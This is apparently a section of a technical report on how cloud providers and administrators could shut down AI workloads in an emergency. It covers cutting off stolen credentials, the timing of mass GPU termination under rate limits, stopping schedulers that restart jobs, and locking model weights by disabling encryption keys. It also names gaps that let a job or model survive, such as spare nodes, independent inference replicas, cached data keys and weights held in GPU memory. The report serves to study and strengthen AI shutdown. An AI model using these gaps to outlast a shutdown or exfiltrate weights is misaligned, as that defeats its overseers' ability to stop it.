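| Seconds to a few minutes later | The key stops working, but the token still works | The key and the token both stop working |
| Minute 30 | The thief can still read files and launch machines | AWS refuses the thief's requests |
| Minute 60 | The token expires | The token expires, after most of an hour in which it was useless |
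| After minute 60 | The GPU machines are still running | The GPU machines are still running |

The session rule cuts the thief's access from an hour to a few minutes at most, if AWS copies changes at its normal speed. If the token had come from a 12-hour session that had just begun, the rule would cut access by almost 12 hours. The engineer also loses access, but can get a new key and start a new session a minute later.

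If the administrator had revoked the sessions but forgotten to disable the key, the thief could have started a new session about 30 seconds later. In either column, the machines the thief launched keep running at the developer's expense until somebody terminates them.

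## Terminating thousands of GPU instances at once

Terminating a machine stops the programs running on it, while disabling a key does not. An administrator can terminate one machine with a request that usually takes a few minutes to complete. A large training job can occupy thousands of machines. At that scale, the provider's limits on request rates can slow the process, and a few machines are likely to have trouble shutting down.

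### From the request to an empty server

AWS documents the sequence in the most detail. An administrator, or their software, sends a TerminateInstances request with a list of machines. According to AWS's *terminate-instances*, one request can name up to 1,000 machines, though AWS recommends smaller batches. A script can safely repeat a request after an error.

When AWS receives a termination request, it first checks whether the sender has permission. A customer can run this check in advance as a "dry run", without terminating any instances, so a company with an emergency stop procedure could rehearse this step as often as it liked.

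AWS also checks for termination protection, a setting that makes it refuse to terminate a machine until someone turns it off. One protected machine blocks the termination of every other machine in the same request and availability zone (a group of data centers within a region), but AWS still terminates machines in other zones. Since a training cluster usually sits in one zone, one protected machine in a request for 1,000 could leave the other 999 running. A single wrong ID can also block the entire request.

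Once AWS accepts a termination request, the instance's state changes to "shutting-down". Billing stops at that moment, according to AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance termination issues*. Programs may still be running, so the end of billing is poor evidence that a job has ended.

The operating system then gets a signal equivalent to pressing the power button. It closes its services and shuts down, which gives programs a chance to save their work. AWS's *How instance termination works* says that customers cannot set how long this takes and that AWS cannot guarantee their shutdown scripts will run.

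If the operating system hangs, AWS forces the machine off, but its documentation is inconsistent about how long it waits first. The command's reference page says AWS tries this after "a short while", while the troubleshooting guide says AWS treats a machine as stuck, and forces it off, after several hours.

Since the summer of 2025, customers have had two ways to speed up termination. The first skips the operating system's shutdown. AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports skipping the operating system shutdown* (2025) suggests it for cases where the data exists elsewhere. The second, force termination, tries a normal shutdown and then cuts the machine off if a time limit passes. AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports force terminate for EC2 instances* (2025) presents it as a remedy for machines stuck in "shutting-down", but the troubleshooting guide excludes machines in that state. Because the two pages conflict,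 a developer in a hurry would do better to put both options in the first request. Doing so may lose data the machine had not yet written to disk, possibly including a half-saved checkpoint.

Termination erases the machine's ordinary memory and its local disks. GPU memory should be erased too, since the next customer could otherwise read it. Whether network disks are deleted depends on how the customer attached them. By default, AWS keeps disks that were attached after launch and extra disks attached at launch through the management website, but deletes extra disks attached at launch from the command line. A developer who starts thousands of machines with a script may therefore lose more data than someone who starts a single machine through the website. Oracle's cloud by default deletes the startup disk but keeps data disks created at launch, according to Oracle's *Terminate an Instance* (2016).

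AWS keeps listing a terminated instance for about an hour, so an operator has time to count the fleet and confirm that every instance has terminated.

### GPU and bare-metal machines

The largest AI jobs often run on bare-metal instances, which behave differently at both the start and end of the termination sequence. On AWS, bare-metal machines with x86 (Intel or AMD) processors do not support the cooperative shutdown described above. Programs on them probably get no warning, which makes it harder to save a final checkpoint but lets the job stop faster.

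Releasing the hardware takes longer. The customer has had full control of the server, so the provider has to clean and check it before anyone else can use it. Oracle says that bare-metal GPU machines can take a long time to terminate and replace for this reason, and it offers customers with dedicated hardware a "Quick Recycle" that skips the standard process. NVIDIA's software for managing bare-metal servers moves each one through several cleanup states after a customer leaves. It also counts servers that have been in one state for too long, so delays here are evidently common enough to track.

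The job has normally ended before the cleaning starts. An Oracle machine shows as "terminating" until the provider has completely removed it, so a long wait in that state doesn't necessarily mean a program is still running.

Few published shutdown times are specific to GPU machines. The clearest come from AWS's Capacity Blocks, which reserve GPU machines for a fixed period. AWS starts shutting down the machines in a block 30 minutes before the reservation ends. For its P6e-GB200 UltraServers, which link many GPUs across several machines, AWS requires customers to terminate their instances at least 60 minutes before the end. These margins presumably also cover cleaning and checks, so they are generous upper estimates of how long AWS expects a healthy machine to take to shut down.

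### How providers limit the rate of requests

Providers limit how many requests a customer can send, so that one customer's runaway script cannot overload the control plane for everyone else. AWS and Azure both use token buckets. Each customer has a bucket that holds up to a fixed number of tokens and refills at a steady rate. Each request uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, the provider rejects requests until new tokens arrive.

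Suppose a customer wants to terminate N machines and names b of them in each request. If the bucket starts full with B tokens and refills at r tokens per second, sending all the requests takes about

max(0, N/b − B) / r seconds.

Stopping every machine takes that long plus the time the slowest one needs to shut down. The formula includes a "max" because a customer whose requests all fit in the bucket can send them at once.

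For TerminateInstances, the bucket holds 100 requests and refills at 5 per second, according to AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*. A second bucket counts machines, holding 1,000 and refilling at 20 per second. Without it, a customer could terminate 100,000 machines almost instantly by naming 1,000 in each of 100 requests. The slower of the two limits determines how long it takes to issue the terminations.

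Both limits apply separately to each account in each region. They cover every request from the account, whether from the website, a command-line tool or another company's software. An emergency script may therefore start with a partly empty bucket because another program has been terminating machines.

### A fleet of 4,096 machines

Terminating 4,096 eight-GPU machines (32,768 GPUs) in one AWS account and region takes 13 minutes and 19 seconds with one request per machine. The first 100 requests use up the initial 100 tokens at once, and the other 3,996 go out at 5 per second.

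When instances are terminated in batches, the limit on machines determines the speed. The first 1,000 go immediately and the remaining 3,096 follow at 20 per second, which takes 2 minutes and 35 seconds. Batches of five are enough to reach that speed, and larger batches are no faster.

Larger batches carry a risk because one protected machine or wrong ID can block others in the batch. Batches of 50 seem a sensible compromise. They need only 82 requests, which fit in the first bucket, and one bad entry holds up at most 49 other machines.

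Removing termination protection could take longer than terminating the machines. If the customer or an intruder had turned it on for all 4,096 machines, somebody would have to turn it off one machine at a time. Those requests appear to fall under AWS's general rate limit for changes, which allows a burst of 50 requests and then 5 per second, so removing the protection would take about 13 and a half minutes.

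Launching is much slower than terminating. The bucket for launches also holds 1,000 machines but refills at only 2 per second, so relaunching the same fleet would take almost 26 minutes. A scheduler or AWS's automatic scaling will launch replacements unless somebody turns it off, but termination can outpace those launches for a while.

AWS raises these limits on request, and recommends asking for no more than three times the current limit at a time. With the refill rate tripled to 60 machines per second, issuing the termination requests would take 52 seconds. A company that expects to need an emergency stop should request the increase in advance, since it goes through a support case.

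### Azure and Google Cloud

Azure applies limits at two points. Every management request first passes through Azure Resource Manager. According to Microsoft's *Understand how Azure Resource Manager throttles requests*, each identity (a user or a program) can send 200 delete requests in a burst and 10 per second after that. All identities together can send 15 times those amounts. Microsoft began moving customers to these limits in 2024.

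The service that runs the virtual machines then applies its own limit. Microsoft allows each subscription 1,500 deletions per region, plus 500 more every minute. A single program deleting 4,096 machines one by one would need about six and a half minutes to get its requests through the first limit. Several programs working in parallel could get through it faster, but they would still need between five and six minutes to get through the second.

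Azure also has tools that send the requests for customers. Scheduled Actions accepts batches of 100 machines, up to 5,000 in one action, and can stop, start or hibernate them. TravisCragg_MSFT (2025) explains in *Announcing General Availability of Scheduled Actions for Azure Virtual Machines* that the tool sends operations at the subscription's own limit and retries those that fail for temporary reasons. Customers therefore don't have to write a script in an emergency, but the tool does not raise the limit. In the announcement's example, a company allows 15 minutes to hibernate 3,000 machines.

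Microsoft's *@azure/arm-computebulkactions package* lists a newer set of requests, called Bulk Actions, that can also delete and deallocate machines. Bulk Actions was still in preview in March 2026, according to documentation from Pulumi (2026), which makes cloud management tools. Microsoft's *Virtual Machines* reference lists a force option for Azure's request to delete a single machine.

The best shortcut on Azure may be to group machines in advance into "scale sets", each of which can be deleted with a single request. A developer with all 4,096 machines in a handful of scale sets could order their deletion in a few seconds, although Azure would still have to shut down each machine.

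Google Cloud gives each project a number of requests per minute instead of using a token bucket, and it resets the count at the start of each minute. In an example in *Compute Engine rate quotas and system limits*, a project that runs out of requests at 10:00:15 has to wait until 10:01:00. Deleting a machine counts against a regional quota, and customers have to look up the size of that quota for their own projects.

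Google also limits how many operations can be in progress at once. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine concurrent operation quotas* gives a default of 500 per project and region for most operations, but deleting machines has a different default, which the page does not state. With a limit of 500 and deletions that each took a minute, clearing 4,096 machines would take a little over eight minutes. A slow deletion delays others because it counts toward the limit until it finishes. A customer can make fewer requests by putting the machines in a managed instance group, Google's equivalent of a scale set, and deleting the group.

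| Method for 4,096 machines in one region | Limit that matters most | Time to issue the requests |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, one machine per request | 100 requests, then 5 per second | 13 min 19 s |
| AWS, batches of 5 or more | 1,000 machines, then 20 per second | 2 min 35 s |
| Azure, one machine per request from one identity | 200 requests, then 10 per second | About 6 min 30 s |
| Azure, several identities in parallel | 1,500 machines, then 500 per minute | 5 to 6 min |
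| Google Cloud | The project's own quotas | Depends on the project |

These times are calculated from published default limits, assuming full buckets, a healthy control plane and no failed requests. The AWS limits and Azure's deletion limit come from documentation for their China regions, and limits in other regions could differ.

### The slowest machine

After sending the last stop request, the customer still has to wait for the remaining machines to shut down. On AWS, a healthy machine normally takes no more than a few minutes, so a batched stop of 4,096 machines should finish in well under 15 minutes if nothing goes wrong.

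When a customer terminates thousands of machines at once, at least one may well get stuck. AWS attributes stuck machines to rare faults such as a frozen operating system or failing hardware. If one termination in 10,000 got stuck, a customer terminating 4,096 machines would have about a one in three chance of at least one stuck machine. At one in 1,000, a stuck machine would be almost certain, and about four would be typical. Without a forced termination, each stuck machine could take several hours to shut down.

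The effect of shutting down only some of the machines depends on the job. In a typical large training run, the GPUs exchange results at every step, so the run stalls soon after the first few machines shut down. The remaining machines can't continue training unless a scheduler restarts the run on them. Inference servers generally work independently, each using one or a few machines, so any that are still running can keep answering requests. To stop all use of a model, the provider has to shut down every server running it.

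### What the provider's own staff can do

These limits all apply to customers. Nothing published suggests that AWS, Microsoft or Google must obey them when stopping a customer's machines, and it would be odd if their internal tools had to wait behind the customer's own requests. Suspending an account also makes much of these calculations unnecessary, since one change of status starts the shutdown, at least at Google and Azure. When Google suspended Railway's account, all of Railway's instances there stopped within minutes.

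Little is public about the internal tools providers use to shut down machines in bulk, and the best public evidence comes from an accident. On 28 February 2017, an AWS employee was investigating a slow billing system in S3, the company's storage service. Following an established procedure, the employee ran a command meant to remove a small number of servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, one of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed more servers than intended.

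Those servers ran AWS's own storage service, so the case is only indirect evidence about customers' machines. Still, it shows that one authorized person could take many servers offline with a single command. A similar tool for customers' machines could stop a large job quickly, but a typing mistake could stop the wrong one.

### Two outages that slowed termination

The calculations above assume a healthy control plane. During Google's outage of 19 and 20 May 2025, Spot VMs got stuck partway through termination. A faulty configuration change had switched off a setting that controlled how a virtual machine's state is reported to Google's other systems. Such changes are supposed to roll out gradually, but the safety checks that enforce this did not trigger, and the change spread quickly.

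The backlog slowed operations on all machine types in some regions, not only on Spot VMs. Google Cloud's preliminary report listed termination problems in 21 regions. Operations slowed most in Iowa and Northern Virginia, where at the peak a typical request took minutes and the slowest took hours. The incident lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes.

A customer who ordered the deletion of 4,096 machines in Iowa at the peak would probably have seen most of them deleted within minutes and some only after hours. Google advised affected customers to use other zones, which would help them create new machines but not delete existing ones.

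Google did not say whether programs were still running on the stuck machines. Many may already have been off, since Google did not charge for them and the fault was in how their states were reported. But the customer could not have confirmed this from Google's management tools. Google has since promised to improve its monitoring of Spot VM deletions and to fix the scaling problems the backlog exposed.

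In the AWS outage of October 2025, the obstacle to terminating instances was that server leases had lapsed. The leases ran out gradually between 11:48 p.m. and 2:24 a.m., so an order sent soon after midnight would have reached more machines than one sent at 2 a.m. A customer terminating thousands of machines that night could have ended up with some shut down and the rest still running.

The problem continued after DynamoDB, the database behind the leases, recovered at 2:25 a.m. The lease system had so many leases to renew at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers began to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again.

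The fix also caused delays, because AWS kept limiting requests for hours after the leases returned. It began relaxing the limits at 11:23 a.m. and reported normal operation at 1:50 p.m. AWS says it mainly rejected requests to launch machines, but it also reports higher error rates and delays across its machine-management requests for the whole period, so an emergency script would have needed to keep retrying.

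AWS later had to work through a backlog of network changes for machines terminated during the outage, so some terminations did go through that night. AWS also relies on the lease to learn when somebody shuts a machine down from the inside, so its management pages could have kept showing such a machine as running after its programs had stopped. Cutting a server's power would probably have left AWS's records out of date in the same way.

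## Stopping the scheduler so that jobs do not restart

Terminating a job's machines does not keep the job stopped if the software that restarts it is still running. That software cannot distinguish a machine that the provider has terminated from one that has broken. Large jobs are interrupted often, so they use this software regularly. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that one of Meta's training jobs, on about 32,000 GPUs, had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day.

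### Software that replaces what fails

A cloud instance group keeps a set number of machines running, so if somebody terminates one, the group automatically launches another. An autoscaler raises or lowers that number to match demand. VMware describes a similar feature in one of its Kubernetes products, which re-creates a failed virtual machine and reattaches the same disk and network address, so anything saved on that disk is still available.

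Schedulers often restart jobs that stop unexpectedly. Kubernetes runs programs in Pods, which are small groups of containers (packaged programs) on one machine, or node. Its controllers compare what is running with what the customer asked for and correct any difference. According to Kubernetes' *Jobs*, the controller for one-off tasks, such as training runs, starts a new Pod if the old one fails or somebody deletes it. When Pods keep failing, it waits 10 seconds before trying again, then 20, then 40, up to a maximum of six minutes. By default it gives up after six retries, for which the waits total ten and a half minutes. Slurm, by default, puts a batch job back in the queue when one of its nodes fails.

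Some developers add their own recovery software on top of the scheduler. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open language models, describes a program that wraps Slurm and has separate commands to submit a run, terminate it, and recover it from the latest valid checkpoint. The team treats automatic restarts as routine. Every 30 minutes, a separate monitor reads the last 35 minutes of training loss, a measure of the model's errors, and relaunches the run from an earlier checkpoint if the loss has jumped. The monitor might relaunch a run that staff had just cancelled, unless cancelling also switches it off.

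Managed training platforms can also restart failed jobs repeatedly. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes 73 days of logs from a Korean cluster of 63 eight-GPU machines, where the platform typically retried a failed training job after 11 minutes. One job failed 30 times in a row, which would take about five and a half hours at that interval.

### The order that works

An administrator should shut these systems off before removing the machines they would replace:

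1. Block new capacity. Set the customer's quota, the cap on how many machines it may have, to zero. This normally leaves existing machines running but prevents instance groups and autoscalers from adding any.
2. Suspend the queues and controllers, including any outside program that submits jobs.
3. Cancel the running jobs and check that their programs have ended.
4. Remove the nodes, by deleting whole instance groups where possible so that nothing is left to replace them.

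A licensing lapse on the Lablup cluster showed that the first step, blocking capacity, stops a job only while the block lasts. After a hardware replacement, nobody renewed some GPU licenses, so the affected machines could not rejoin the pool. The training job needed 60 machines, and its automatic retries failed for hours because too few were available. Because the retries continued, the job could start again once enough machines came back.

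A quota also does not affect spare machines that are already running. Salpekar and colleagues keep some on standby to replace failed ones, because restarting the whole job through Meta's internal cloud could take up to five minutes. The Lablup cluster had three spares for a 60-machine job. If an administrator sets the quota to zero and then starts terminating nodes, the scheduler can still move the job onto the spares, so the second step has to come before the fourth.

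In Kubernetes, suspending a training job can cover both the second and third steps. The controller deletes the job's running Pods and creates no more until somebody resumes the job. *KEP-2232*, the design proposal for this feature, compares the effect to reducing the number of Pods the job may run at once to zero. For an inference service, the administrator instead sets the number of copies to zero.

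### Cancelling a job in Slurm

Slurm cancels a job by sending signals, which are short messages from the operating system to a program. According to Debian's copy of the Slurm manual, Slurm first wakes any paused part of the job, then sends SIGTERM, which asks the program to exit and lets it save its work first. After a waiting period, 30 seconds by default, Slurm sends SIGKILL, which the program can't catch or ignore.

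In Slurm, an administrator can filter jobs by user, name or partition (queue) and cancel every match with one command. SchedMD, which develops Slurm, documents an option that sends the cancellations as a single request to the central server, which greatly improves performance. Cancelling only a step within a job leaves the job in place, holding its machines.

In SchedMD's *Ticket 14265*, a support engineer explains that a program can survive even SIGKILL while stuck in "uninterruptible sleep", usually because of trouble with a network file system. In the case reported there, Slurm sent SIGKILL on a GPU node, waited 60 seconds, and then gave up on the job. When this happens, Slurm drains the node, meaning it assigns no new work there.

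A program may remain on a drained node, so an administrator who needs certainty should reboot or terminate the machine. Canceling jobs before cutting off their storage reduces this risk, because locking the network file system first could leave programs waiting on it that no signal can end.

### Cancelling a job in Kubernetes

Kubernetes follows a similar sequence. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, deleting a Pod starts a grace period of 30 seconds by default. The kubelet, the agent on each node, sends SIGTERM to the main program in each container, then SIGKILL to whatever is still running when the period ends. A customer can set a much longer period, but an administrator can override it in the delete command.

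The default may be too short for a training job to save a final checkpoint. Saves on the Lablup cluster took an estimated 18 to 32 seconds, depending on the stage of training, and a program may have to finish its current training step before saving. A provider that wants to preserve the customer's work should allow a few minutes.

A Pod may have a finalizer, a marker that prevents Kubernetes from deleting the Pod's record until other software has finished cleaning up. If that software has crashed, Kubernetes can list the Pod as "Terminating" for hours after its programs have ended. Removing the finalizer by hand clears the record.

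Force deletion removes a Pod's record at once, without waiting for the node to confirm that the Pod has stopped. If the node is cut off from the central server, the Pod can disappear from the list while its programs keep running. An administrator who uses force deletion to clear a stuck Pod should therefore check the node itself.

Cutting nodes off from the central server can increase the number of running copies of a program. Kubernetes treats a node it can't reach as failed and evicts its Pods after five minutes. Controllers then start replacements on other nodes, but the original programs may still be running on the disconnected ones.

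### Shutting down only the control servers

A scheduler's central server is also a control plane, and shutting it down leaves the jobs running. In Kubernetes, the kubelets keep running their existing Pods even if the server loses its database, and restarting a kubelet does not stop its Pods either. However, Google Cloud notes that workloads that rely on the control plane may be disrupted, which could include a training job that looks up its other workers through Kubernetes.

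Killing the programs by hand may not work while the central server is down. If the customer has set a container to restart on failure, the kubelet restarts it on the same node without contacting the central server. An administrator logged in to the node would have to stop the kubelet first, then the containers.

Shutting down the control servers can still be useful as part of a larger stop, because the cluster then cannot assign the job to other nodes while the provider terminates machines. But the stored instructions survive, so if somebody turns the servers back on and nodes are available, Kubernetes will try to run whatever it was running before.

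### Why training stalls and inference continues

Most large training runs are synchronous, so losing a few machines stalls the whole run until it restarts from its last checkpoint on a full set of machines. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting training performance, describes restarts of a single process, a Pod or the whole job.

The wait grows with the size of the job. *SPARe* (2026) cites evidence that, for jobs using more than 32 GPUs, the time between failures falls in proportion to the number of GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that with 100,000 GPUs a failure would occur every 18 minutes and recovery would take up to 10 minutes, leaving the cluster training only 44 percent of the time.

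Meta divided the GPUs into groups that can train without each other, so that when a machine fails, its group drops out and the others continue. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3. It also makes training much harder to stop by removing a few machines.

An inference service runs independent copies, called replicas, so when some disappear it sends their traffic to the others. A replacement also starts quickly because there is no progress to recover. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a restart time of under 60 seconds for a failed inference instance, although this is a rule of thumb for a 512-GPU system, and a very large model would take longer to load.

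### Removing 1 percent of the nodes

Suppose a provider removes 20 nodes, about 1 percent, from a training job on 2,048 eight-GPU nodes. At Meta's failure rate, a job of this size would already be interrupted four to five times a day, so its recovery software would run regularly.

Salpekar and colleagues save a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so checkpoints are about 33 minutes apart. A stop at a random moment loses half of that on average, or about 17 minutes of work. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that restarting takes up to 10 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. Restarting should be faster with 16,384 GPUs, since Meta's software took 17 seconds to set up communication among 16,000 GPUs, compared with about 200 seconds for 98,000. Other software can be far slower. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which this setup took 1,000 seconds with only 2,048 GPUs.

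If the restart takes 10 minutes, removing 20 nodes sets the whole job back by about 27 minutes, or roughly 7,300 GPU-hours. Removing the same number of nodes from an inference service with 2,048 single-node replicas cuts its capacity by 1 percent.

| | Training job on 2,048 nodes | Inference service with 2,048 replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after losing 20 nodes | All training stops | 2,028 replicas keep answering |
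| Work lost | 17 minutes on average, 33 at most | Requests in progress on 20 replicas |
| Recovery with spare nodes | Up to about 10 minutes | About a minute, longer for very large models |
| Without spare nodes | Stopped until the developer finds 20 more or shrinks the job | Runs with 1 percent less capacity |
| Nodes to remove for a lasting stop | More than the number of spares, with new capacity blocked | All 2,048, with new capacity blocked |

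If the job had spares in the same proportion as the Lablup cluster, it would have about 102 spare nodes, and the provider would have to remove at least 103 nodes to keep it from restarting at full size. Even then, the developer might reconfigure the job to run on fewer nodes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes software that drops the failed node and continues with the others in under two minutes.

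Lablup reports slower recovery than Meta. In its main training stage, checkpoints were 2.2 hours apart, each failure lost an average of 0.98 hours of progress, and reloading took an average of 33 minutes. In the four cases where automatic retries restored training, the median downtime was 1.9 hours. In a cluster like that, removing 20 nodes could delay training by nearly three hours.

With Meta's newer design, the effect on training depends on which nodes the provider removes. Suppose the 2,048 nodes are in 16 groups of 128. If all 20 removed nodes belong to one group, the other 15 groups keep training at almost full speed. If the provider picks the 20 at random, it interrupts about 12 groups on average, and the other four could in principle continue. To interrupt every group, it needs to remove only 16 nodes, one from each, but it would have to know which group each node belongs to.

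The inference service degrades gradually and can answer some requests until its last replica is gone. If it normally uses 70 percent of its capacity, it can lose 614 of its 2,048 replicas before it has to slow down or turn away users. A provider trying to stop a harmful model would still leave about 20 working copies if it shut down 99 percent of them.

### When the customer runs the scheduler

How much control a provider has over the scheduler depends on who operates it. In a managed Kubernetes service, the provider runs the central server and its database. Akamai, for example, hides both from customers of its managed service and excludes customers' own applications from its support. Such a provider can technically suspend jobs through the central server, although its contracts and internal rules may restrict this access.

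Many AI developers instead rent plain machines and install Slurm or Kubernetes themselves. The provider normally cannot log in to the scheduler. It can ask the customer to cancel the job, which is the gentlest option because the program gets time to save a checkpoint. If the customer is unreachable, refuses, or has lost control of its administrator accounts to an intruder, the provider has to act on the instances directly.

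To keep jobs from restarting, the provider first blocks new machines, then shuts down the instances that host the scheduler, if it can identify them, and then terminates the rest. Without the scheduler, nothing can move the job onto a surviving node while the provider terminates the others. This doesn't work if the scheduler runs at another provider. It could then send the job to machines there if it can reach a checkpoint, which may be stored outside the training cluster. The K2 Team, for example, routinely copies its checkpoints from the training cluster to Amazon's storage service.

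If the scheduler's disk survives, the job stays in the customer's queue even after the provider terminates the nodes. Someone with access to the scheduler should delete the job before the provider lifts the block on new machines. Otherwise, it may restart as soon as enough nodes are available.

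## Locking stored model weights by disabling or destroying encryption keys

A developer whose machines are gone can still resume from a saved checkpoint. Deleting the checkpoint would prevent this, but it requires finding every file, and the developer would lose weeks of work if the stop was a mistake. Providers encrypt the files they store, so an administrator can instead disable the key needed to read them. A single request can lock every file that depends on the key, and the administrator can reverse it with another request.

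### Envelope encryption of one checkpoint

Each hyperscaler runs a key management service, which holds keys and uses them on request: AWS KMS, Google's Cloud KMS and Microsoft's Azure Key Vault. Suppose a training job saves one checkpoint file to AWS's S3 storage service under a master key that the developer controls. AWS calls the pattern envelope encryption, and it works like this:

1. S3 asks the key service for a data key, a new key for this file alone.
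2. The key service creates the data key and encrypts a copy of it with the master key.
3. S3 encrypts the file with the data key and stores the encrypted copy of the data key beside it.
4. When an inference server loads the file, S3 sends the encrypted data key to the key service. If the server's role may use the master key, the key service decrypts the data key, and S3 uses it to decrypt the file.

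The master key stays inside a tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module and does not encrypt the checkpoint directly. Blocking the master key therefore takes effect at step 4, the next time a service needs the data key decrypted. A service that already has the decrypted data key can keep using it.

According to Microsoft, the customer's key on Azure protects a root data key for a whole storage account. Disabling the customer's key therefore locks much more than one file.

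### Denying, disabling and destroying

In Google Cloud's terminology, an administrator can "revoke" a key by denying access to it, disabling it or destroying it.

Denying access changes who may use the master key. On AWS, the key service checks whether the particular requester has permission, so an administrator can block the inference service's role without affecting the training job's role. On Google Cloud, according to the company, the storage service decrypts files through its own account, called a service agent, for anyone allowed to read them. Removing one engineer's permission on the key would therefore not stop that engineer from downloading the checkpoint. The administrator has to either remove the service agent's permission, which locks out everybody, or deny the engineer access to the files.

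Disabling the master key makes it unusable for everyone, but the key service keeps it. This blocks saving as well as loading, because a new file needs a new data key. A training job therefore has to save any final checkpoint before the key is disabled.

Destroying removes the master key for good, and the providers impose a waiting period first.

| | AWS KMS | Google Cloud KMS | Azure Key Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
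| Time for disabling to take effect | Typically less than a few seconds, sometimes several minutes | Typically up to 1 minute, exceptionally several hours | Disk reads and writes generally start to fail after 1 hour |
| Wait before destruction | 7 to 30 days, 30 by default | 1 to 120 days, 30 by default | 7 to 90 days, 90 by default |
| How to reverse disabling | Enable the key | Enable the key version, which works at once | Enable the key |
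| How to reverse destruction | Cancel before the wait ends | Restore before the wait ends, then enable | Recover before the wait ends |

The AWS delay comes from eventual consistency, as it does for permission changes. The AWS figures in the table are for changes to its key service in general. Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency* suggests getting around Google's delay by also removing the user's permission on the key, since permission changes take effect "within seconds". Google's guide to access changes gives longer times for permission changes, so an administrator who needs to act quickly should do both and not rely on either taking effect first.

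Microsoft's one-hour figure for Azure applies to virtual machine disks. For files in Azure Storage, Microsoft says that reads and writes fail for all users once the key is disabled, but it doesn't say how soon this starts.

Disabling only one version or copy of a key can leave model weights readable. On Google Cloud, rotating a key creates a new version to encrypt new files, but older files stay encrypted under older versions. If a key was rotated during a training run, disabling only the newest version would leave the early checkpoints readable. AWS lets customers copy a key to other regions, and an administrator has to disable each copy separately.

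### What the waiting period is for

A key scheduled for destruction stops working as soon as the waiting period begins, so on the first day destruction locks the weights no better than disabling the key does. The waiting period exists because destruction is irreversible, and without it an intruder who gained control of a developer's keys could ruin every checkpoint with one command. It gives the owner at least a day on Google Cloud and at least a week on AWS to notice and cancel.

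AWS customers choose the waiting period when they schedule a key's deletion, and the deletion can happen up to 24 hours late. Google Cloud customers set the waiting period when they create the key and can't change it afterwards, according to Google Cloud's *Key version states*. A developer that accepted the 30-day default therefore can't shorten it in an emergency.

Azure fixes the retention period when the customer creates the vault that holds the keys. During that period, a deleted vault or key can be recovered. An administrator can also permanently delete, or "purge", it unless the customer has turned on purge protection. Microsoft leaves purge protection off by default but requires it for keys that protect Azure Storage, so the shortest wait before a key to stored checkpoints is permanently deleted is normally seven days.

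AWS customers who have copied a key to several regions wait longer, because the waiting period for the original key begins only after all the regional copies are deleted. If each stage takes the minimum seven days, destroying the whole set takes at least 14 days.

The waiting period also helps confirm that a workload has stopped. AWS customers can set an alarm that goes off when anyone tries to use a key awaiting deletion. The alarm will go off if a forgotten copy of the inference service restarts and tries to load its weights.

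### Cached keys, attached disks and GPU memory

Calling the key service for every file adds expense and delay, so services sometimes reuse a key they already have. S3 does this if the customer has turned on bucket keys. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* reports that this cuts the cost of key requests by up to 99 percent. S3 keeps a temporary key for each requester, and while that key lasts, S3 doesn't call the key service or check the master key's access rules. AWS wrote in 2022 that the caching lasts a few minutes. Without bucket keys, S3 calls the key service at every request, and the lock applies as soon as the change to the key has spread.

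Disks attached to running machines can stay readable for much longer. When an AWS machine attaches an encrypted network disk, AWS decrypts the disk's data key once and places it in the server's Nitro hardware, which encrypts and decrypts all data passing between the machine and the disk. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* states that disabling the master key has no immediate effect on the machine or the disk. The data key stays in the hardware until somebody detaches the disk, and nobody can then reattach the disk unless the master key becomes usable again.

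Azure, by contrast, automatically shuts down every virtual machine with a disk that uses a key if the customer disables or deletes that key or lets it expire. The machines won't start again until the customer enables the key or assigns a new one. A developer whose GPU machines all start from disks under one key can therefore stop the whole fleet by disabling the key, but can also stop it accidentally by forgetting to renew the key.

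On Google Cloud, revoking a key by default stops new machines from starting with a disk encrypted with it but does not shut down machines already running. If a customer selects automatic shutdown when creating a machine, Google shuts it down within seven hours of the revocation, according to Google Cloud's *Protect resources with Cloud KMS keys*. For Cloud Run, Google's service for running programs without managing servers, Google Cloud's *EncryptionKeyRevocationAction* lists one setting that only prevents new instances and another that also shuts down existing ones.

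Local disks, the fast drives inside the server, are another gap. Developers often copy weights there so that a program can restart without downloading them again. On Google Cloud, customers cannot encrypt these disks with their own keys. Google manages the keys and deletes them when the machine is terminated. Disabling the developer's key would therefore lock the original weights in storage but leave the copy on each server readable.

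Weights already in GPU memory do not depend on the key, because the inference server holds them there decrypted. They remain until the program ends or the machine loses power.

### How long the weights stay exposed

For files in storage, the exposure has a simple upper limit. Let P be the propagation delay and C the longest time any service keeps a decrypted data key. The last moment at which a service can obtain a data key is P after the administrator disables the master key, and the service can use it for at most C after that. New reads must therefore stop within

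P + C

of the change. A download already under way at that moment may still finish.

The limit is short when C is short. For an attached AWS disk, C is as long as the disk stays attached, so the formula gives no useful limit. For a model in GPU memory, the exposure lasts until the process ends, regardless of P and C.

Suppose a developer stores a model's 4 TB of weights in S3 and serves the model from 400 servers in 100 groups of four. Each group holds one complete copy of the weights, with 1 TB on each server, and each server reads from storage at 5 GB per second. Suppose also that the delay P is 5 seconds on a normal day and 5 minutes on a bad one, and that the delay C is 5 minutes with bucket keys on.

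| Situation | P + C | What a server can read in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day, bucket keys off | 5 seconds | 25 GB, or 2.5 percent of its share |
| Normal day, bucket keys on | 5 minutes 5 seconds | Its full 1 TB share, which takes 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Slow propagation, bucket keys on | 10 minutes | Its full share, with more than 6 minutes to spare |

With bucket keys on, a new group of four servers could start loading the weights after the administrator disabled the key and still be answering users a few minutes later. A thief already downloading the weights through four equally fast machines could also finish. If the developer had turned bucket keys off, the thief would get almost nothing.

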